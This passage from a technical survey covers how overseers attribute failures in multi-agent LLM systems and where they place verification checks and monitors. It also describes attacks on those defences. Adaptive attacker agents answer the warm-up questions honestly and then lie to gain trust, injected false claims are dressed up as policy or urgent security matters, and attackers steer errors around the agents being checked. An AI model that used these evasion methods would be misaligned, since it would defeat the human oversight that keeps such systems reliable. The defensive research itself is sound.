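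*CausalFlow* (2026) reruns the later steps where it can. A language model proposes several corrections for a step, and the step counts as a cause if any of them turns failure into success. This rule can blame harmless steps, because agents may succeed on a second try by luck. If a rerun without any correction succeeds 20% of the time, five reruns produce at least one success 67% of the time, even if the corrections have no effect. According to *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026), the ReplayRCA method accounts for this luck by comparing each corrected run with a placebo, a rerun that keeps the original action. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent generate the step again and measures how the distribution of outcomes shifts, but its validation used only synthetic cases.

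The test requires many reruns because each correction has to be compared with a placebo. If a corrected run succeeds 60% of the time and an uncorrected one 20%, it takes ten reruns of each for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Testing all 16 steps of a run would therefore take 320 partial reruns.

Combining replay with bisection saves most of that. The overseer can keep the first eight steps, let the agents redo the rest 20 times, and count the successes. If the success rate is near 20%, the damage was done in those eight steps, and if it is near 60%, the damage came later. Four rounds of this take 80 partial reruns, equivalent to about 40 full runs, and find the right step about 90% of the time. The overseer doesn't need to know what the mistake was or how to correct it. The reruns are also independent, unlike repeated readings of one text. The method fails if several small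 mistakes gradually lower the chance of success.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) repeats a single decision with changed information, on the grounds that full reruns are costly and may diverge for unrelated reasons. Each try takes one model call, but it shows only whether the decision improves, not whether the run would have succeeded.

To replay a failure, the overseer must restore the state the agents were working in. This can be hard or impossible because websites change, a random seed may be missing from the log, and an email can't be unsent. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* therefore treats whether an archived failure can be reconstructed well enough to test as a separate question.

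### When several agents could have stopped the error

Suppose that A1 misreads a date, A copies it, and P copies it from A, though either A or P could have looked it up. Correcting any of the three would prevent the failure. Zhang and colleagues' rule blames A1 because its mistake came first. That makes sense for an overseer who wants fewer mistakes, but an overseer who wants to know why nobody caught the mistake should look at A and P. *ReplayRCA* (2026) points out that an effective repair may, but need not, coincide with the earliest cause of a failure, so a replay alone doesn't show which agent to blame.

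Now suppose that A and B make unrelated mistakes, and that either mistake alone would spoil the answer. If the overseer corrects only one of them and replays the run, it still fails, so replay doesn't reveal a single cause. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, whichever agent erred first is to blame, because the definition assumes that every step after the corrected one also goes right. An overseer who repaired only that agent would see the same task fail again. Such cases may be common where agents make many mistakes. *VERSE* found that two planted faults together made 81% of successful runs fail, more than either fault alone.

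Some methods divide responsibility using Shapley values, which average how much each repair adds over all possible orders of making the repairs. Two agents each get half the responsibility whether correcting either one would have saved the run or both needed correcting, so the overseer can't tell from the scores whether one repair is enough. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) avoids this by searching for every smallest set of repairs that works. In the first example, these sets are A1 alone, A alone and P alone, and in the second, the only set is A and B together.

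*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that models appear to do poorly at this task mainly because benchmarks accept only one answer where several are defensible. The argument has some merit, since the experts who labeled Who&When were unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. But accepting more answers also makes random guesses more likely to be right. If three of nine steps count as correct, a random guess is right a third of the time.

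In some failures, no agent is at fault. If A asks for "the date" and A1 sends the contract date when A wanted the launch date, both messages are reasonable on their own, and the mistake lies in the exchange between them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a scheme that records the connection where a fault arose and, separately, the component that needs repair. Here the fault arose in the connection between A and A1, and the repair may be a line in A's instructions telling it to specify which date it wants.

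## Does checking the influential agents contain the errors?

Checking an influential agent stops its own errors, but stops other agents' errors only when they pass through that agent. The best agent to check can therefore differ from the agent whose errors spread furthest. In the team of thirteen, P is both, and a perfect check on P cuts the average cascade by 41%. In experiments with language-model agents, verifying only the hubs' claims let through almost as few errors on average as verifying every agent's claims, but results differed greatly between systems.

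### The best place to stop an error

Suppose an error starts at a random agent in the team of thirteen and crosses each line with probability 0.5. A perfectly checked agent never adopts an error or passes one on, so an error that starts there counts as zero adopters. The last column gives the average cascade when an attacker knows which agents the overseer checks and picks the best starting point.

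| Agents checked | Random start | Attacker's best start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.34 | 4.75 |
| One worker | 2.97 | 4.50 |
| One lead | 2.24 | 3.63 |
| P | 1.96 | 2.50 |
| P and one lead | 1.54 | 2.50 |
| Two leads | 1.38 | 3.00 |
| P and two leads | 1.12 | 2.50 |
| Three leads | 0.77 | 1.00 |

Checking P prevents 1.38 adoptions per error. Of these, 0.37 are adoptions of errors that start at P, and 0.29 are P's own adoptions of other agents' errors. The remaining 0.72, more than half, are adoptions of errors that P would have relayed from one agent to others, and influence does not measure this relaying.

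An agent that broadcasts without reading other agents' output doesn't pass on their errors. If a search agent of this kind is added and all thirteen other agents read its notes, an error in those notes reaches 10.9 agents on average, more than twice as many as an error from P. When all fourteen agents are equally likely to err, the average cascade is 3.88 agents. Checking P lowers it to 2.50, but checking the search agent lowers it only to 3.10, because the other agents' errors spread as before. Checking the search agent is better only if it errs more than about 1.9 times as often as each of the others.

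An agent's error rate can also matter more than its position. If A1 errs in 30 runs out of 100 and every other agent errs in 1, the original team averages 1.27 adoptions per run. Checking A1 reduces this to 0.39, checking its lead A reduces it to 0.58, and checking P reduces it to 0.84.

### Detecting errors early

An overseer who can't block messages may still want to notice errors soon. *Cost-effective outbreak detection in networks* (2007) studies where to place sensors in a water network to detect contamination quickly, and treats choosing which blogs to read for news as the same problem. Leskovec (2017) lists three possible aims: detecting outbreaks early, detecting as many as possible, and limiting the number of people affected.

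Each aim defines a penalty $\pi_i(t)$ for noticing outbreak $i$ at time $t$. The value of a set $S$ of monitors is the penalty it avoids on average:

$$f(S)=\sum_i P(i)\,\bigl[\pi_i(\infty)-\pi_i(T(S,i))\bigr].$$

Here $P(i)$ is the probability of outbreak $i$, and $T(S,i)$ is the time when a monitor first detects it. Stanford's *Outbreak Detection in Networks* proves that this value has diminishing returns for all three aims. If all monitors cost the same, choosing them greedily therefore achieves at least 63% of the maximum, as it does for seeds.

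When errors cross lines equally easily in both directions, the best monitors for detecting the most errors are also the best seeds. A monitor at P detects 37% of the errors that start at random agents, and monitors at two leads detect 51%. With one-way lines, a good monitor can be a poor seed. A report writer that no other agent reads has an influence of 1, but if it reads all thirteen agents, it detects 76% of their errors, though it may do so too late to protect the others.

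How much damage an alarm prevents depends on when it goes off. If it stops the whole team as soon as the monitored agent adopts the error, the average cascade falls from 3.34 to 2.33 with the monitor at P and to 2.44 with the monitor at a lead. Blocking errors at P lowers the average further, to 1.96, because P then never adopts them.

Detecting false claims achieves very little unless the system also acts on them. Xie and colleagues tested a defence that identifies false claims and blocks them. Without the blocking, 96.9% of final products contained the error, compared with 97.8% with no defence. They also found that the erroneous material built up before a correction amounted to 1.0 polluted rounds when the correction came at step 2 and 3.9 when it came at step 6. This measure rises with delay almost by definition, so it doesn't show that it is harder to get agents to accept late corrections.

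### Verifying hubs or verifying everyone

Xie and colleagues' defence intercepts every message between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares each claim with a record of confirmed claims. A claim that follows from the record goes through. If a claim contradicts the record, the software returns the whole message to the agent that wrote it, with the conflicting evidence and a request to rewrite it. If the claim still contradicts the record after a fixed number of attempts, the software removes it.

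Most of the overhead comes from claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. The lightest policy lets these through labelled as unverified. The middle policy verifies only those from hubs, which Xie and colleagues define by function as agents that aggregate, summarise or decide. The strictest policy verifies all of them. Verification combines a search for outside evidence with a judgement by GPT-4o-mini.

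The averages cover three frameworks and three versions of an injected false claim: stated plainly, presented as company policy, and presented as an urgent security matter.

| | Screening only | Hubs verified | Everyone verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final products with the error | 11% | 7% | 6% |
| Usable products without the error | 88% | 91% | 93% |
| Tokens per usable product | 21,227 | 30,844 | 57,610 |
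| Seconds per usable product | 150 | 180 | 218 |

On these averages, verifying only the hubs uses 54% of the tokens and comes within two percentage points of verifying everyone, both in keeping the error out and in delivering usable products. But screening against the record already provides most of the benefit, and the results for each framework weaken the case for checking only the hubs.

| Framework | Products with the error: screening / hubs / everyone | Thousands of tokens: screening / hubs / everyone |
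|---|---|---|
| AutoGen (mesh) | 1.7% / 2.8% / 0.3% | 30.7 / 30.8 / 79.5 |
| LangGraph (star) | 23.6% / 13.9% / 15.3% | 14.5 / 38.6 / 38.8 |
| MetaGPT (pipeline) | 6.4% / 4.7% / 1.7% | 16.5 / 23.8 / 51.5 |

In AutoGen, the hub policy cost the same as screening alone, so it apparently verified almost nothing, presumably because a mesh has no obvious hub. In LangGraph, it cost the same as verifying everyone, presumably because nearly all uncertain claims came through the supervisor. Only the MetaGPT runs provide a real test of hub verification. The error survived in 23 of 360 runs with screening alone, 17 with hub verification and 6 with full verification. Hub verification therefore achieved about a third of the reduction that full verification did, but the difference between 23 and 17 could easily be chance.

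The result is more favourable for a star network. Verifying LangGraph's hub reduced infected products from 41.7% to 14.2% when a false claim was presented as company policy, and verifying every agent did no better. When the claim was presented as a security matter, 23.3% of products were infected whether the system verified no agents, only the hub, or every agent.

Xie and colleagues did not directly measure how much correct information the defence holds back. The nearest measure is the share of products that were uninfected but unusable, which averaged only one or two percent under each policy. Two other defences did far worse. One replaced whole messages it judged unsafe with a placeholder. It kept the error out of 79% of products, but only 11% were both uninfected and usable. The other restricted which agent could act next. It kept the error out of 76% of products, but only 16% were both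 uninfected and usable.

Verification may still lose some useful information without spoiling the product. In MetaGPT, when the false claim was presented as company policy, full verification kept 95.0% of products uninfected, but only 89.2% were both uninfected and usable. With hub verification, both figures were 88.3%. The component that compares claims with the record also seems to identify only about half of the claims the record supports, judging by its scores in a small separate test. The rest get an unverified label or need a further check.

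The comparison may also overstate how well verification works, because the software could consult a knowledge base that Xie and colleagues had built themselves. A company's agents often make claims about a project that no such knowledge base covers.

### Trusting some agents less

An overseer can tell agents whom to believe instead of blocking claims. Abedini and colleagues have the system's owner ask questions with known answers and score the first answer each agent gives, before that agent hears from the others. The owner then attaches a trust score to every message and instructs the recipient to give trusted senders more weight.

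The experiments tested three ways of setting the scores. In the warm-up version, every agent answers ten questions before the real work, and its score is then fixed at the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right keeps a score of 0.64. In the sparse version, all agents start at 0.5, and the owner updates the scores on a random 20% of the real questions. The combined version uses a warm-up and then sparse updates.

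The table shows how often honest agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly and starts lying afterwards.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no defence | 49% | 22% | 19% | 9% | 10% |
| Ordinary, sparse | 35% | 5% | 2% | 2% | 16% |
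| Ordinary, warm-up | 21% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Adaptive, warm-up | 78% | 61% | 83% | 95% | 46% |
| Adaptive, combined | 36% | 8% | 35% | 15% | 17% |

The warm-up lowers an ordinary attacker's average success rate from 22% to 7%, but it raises an adaptive attacker's rate to 73%, because the defence's own instructions direct honest agents to follow the attacker. The combined version brings the average back to 22%, the same as with no defence, though it helps two of the five models and hurts the other three. All versions score only an agent's first answer, so an attacker that starts with the right answer and switches to a wrong one during the discussion would remain trusted.

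Trust scores may also help least at a hub. In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which treats beliefs as weighted averages, an agent that reads only one other gives that source all of its peer weight, whatever the source's score. Every worker in the team of thirteen reads only its lead. Adding honest agents does not solve this either. By the formulas of Abedini and colleagues, with $\gamma=0.2$ and $\alpha=0.5$, a stubborn hub has a two-thirds share of the group's final belief even in an infinitely large star. If agents weight their sources equally, the share of a stubborn agent at the edge, or in a mesh, falls towards zero as agents are added.

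### How a check can fail

**The checked agent becomes a single point of failure.** If P's check misses errors at random, P is still the best single agent to check as long as the check catches at least 80% of them, even when the alternative is a perfect check on one lead. An overseer can reduce the dependence on P by spreading checks across the leads, which also makes the average cascade smaller once the budget covers two agents. Mistakes are more serious with a shared record. Once the defence of Xie and colleagues has confirmed a false claim, its rules let every repetition through and block any correction, so a shared record needs its own audit.

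**The checker may miss the same errors as the agents.** When agents reviewed their own messages before sending them, the disguised false claims still ended up in 81% to 99% of final products. These agents also lacked the outside evidence that the full defence could consult, so the result doesn't show how much of the failure came from using the same model. A different kind of checker can be stricter. In the small separate test, GPT-4o-mini accepted 20.5% of unsupported claims as supported, while a small model trained to compare statements accepted 2.3%. Giving the checker evidence the agents lacked probably matters at least as much as using a different model.

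**The influential agents change with the workflow.** Suppose the three leads start to message each other directly, and errors also cross these new links with probability 0.5. Without checks, the average cascade rises to 5.07. Checking P now lowers it only to 3.76, because errors can go around P, while checking one lead lowers it to 2.70. An overseer who kept checking P would have larger average cascades than the original team had with no checks. Xie and colleagues partly address this by choosing hubs based on what they do in the current run, but their experiments keep the graph fixed. If the overseer can see recent logs, recomputing the best checkpoints from them takes little work.

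**An attacker may avoid the checked agents.** Even then, a check can limit the damage. With P checked, an attacker's best starting point is a lead, where an error reaches 2.50 agents, compared with 4.75 from an unchecked P. The overseer can make avoidance harder by hiding which agents it checks or by checking some others at random. Xie and colleagues leave attackers who adapt during a run to future work, but the trust experiments suggest that such attackers can undo much of a defence's benefit.

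Planning for this attacker also changes which agents to check. Two leads are the best pair to check against random errors, but P and one lead are better against an attacker who knows the list. If an overseer starts with P and adds leads one at a time, the first two leads don't improve the worst case. Checking the three leads without P would confine every error to the agent where it starts.
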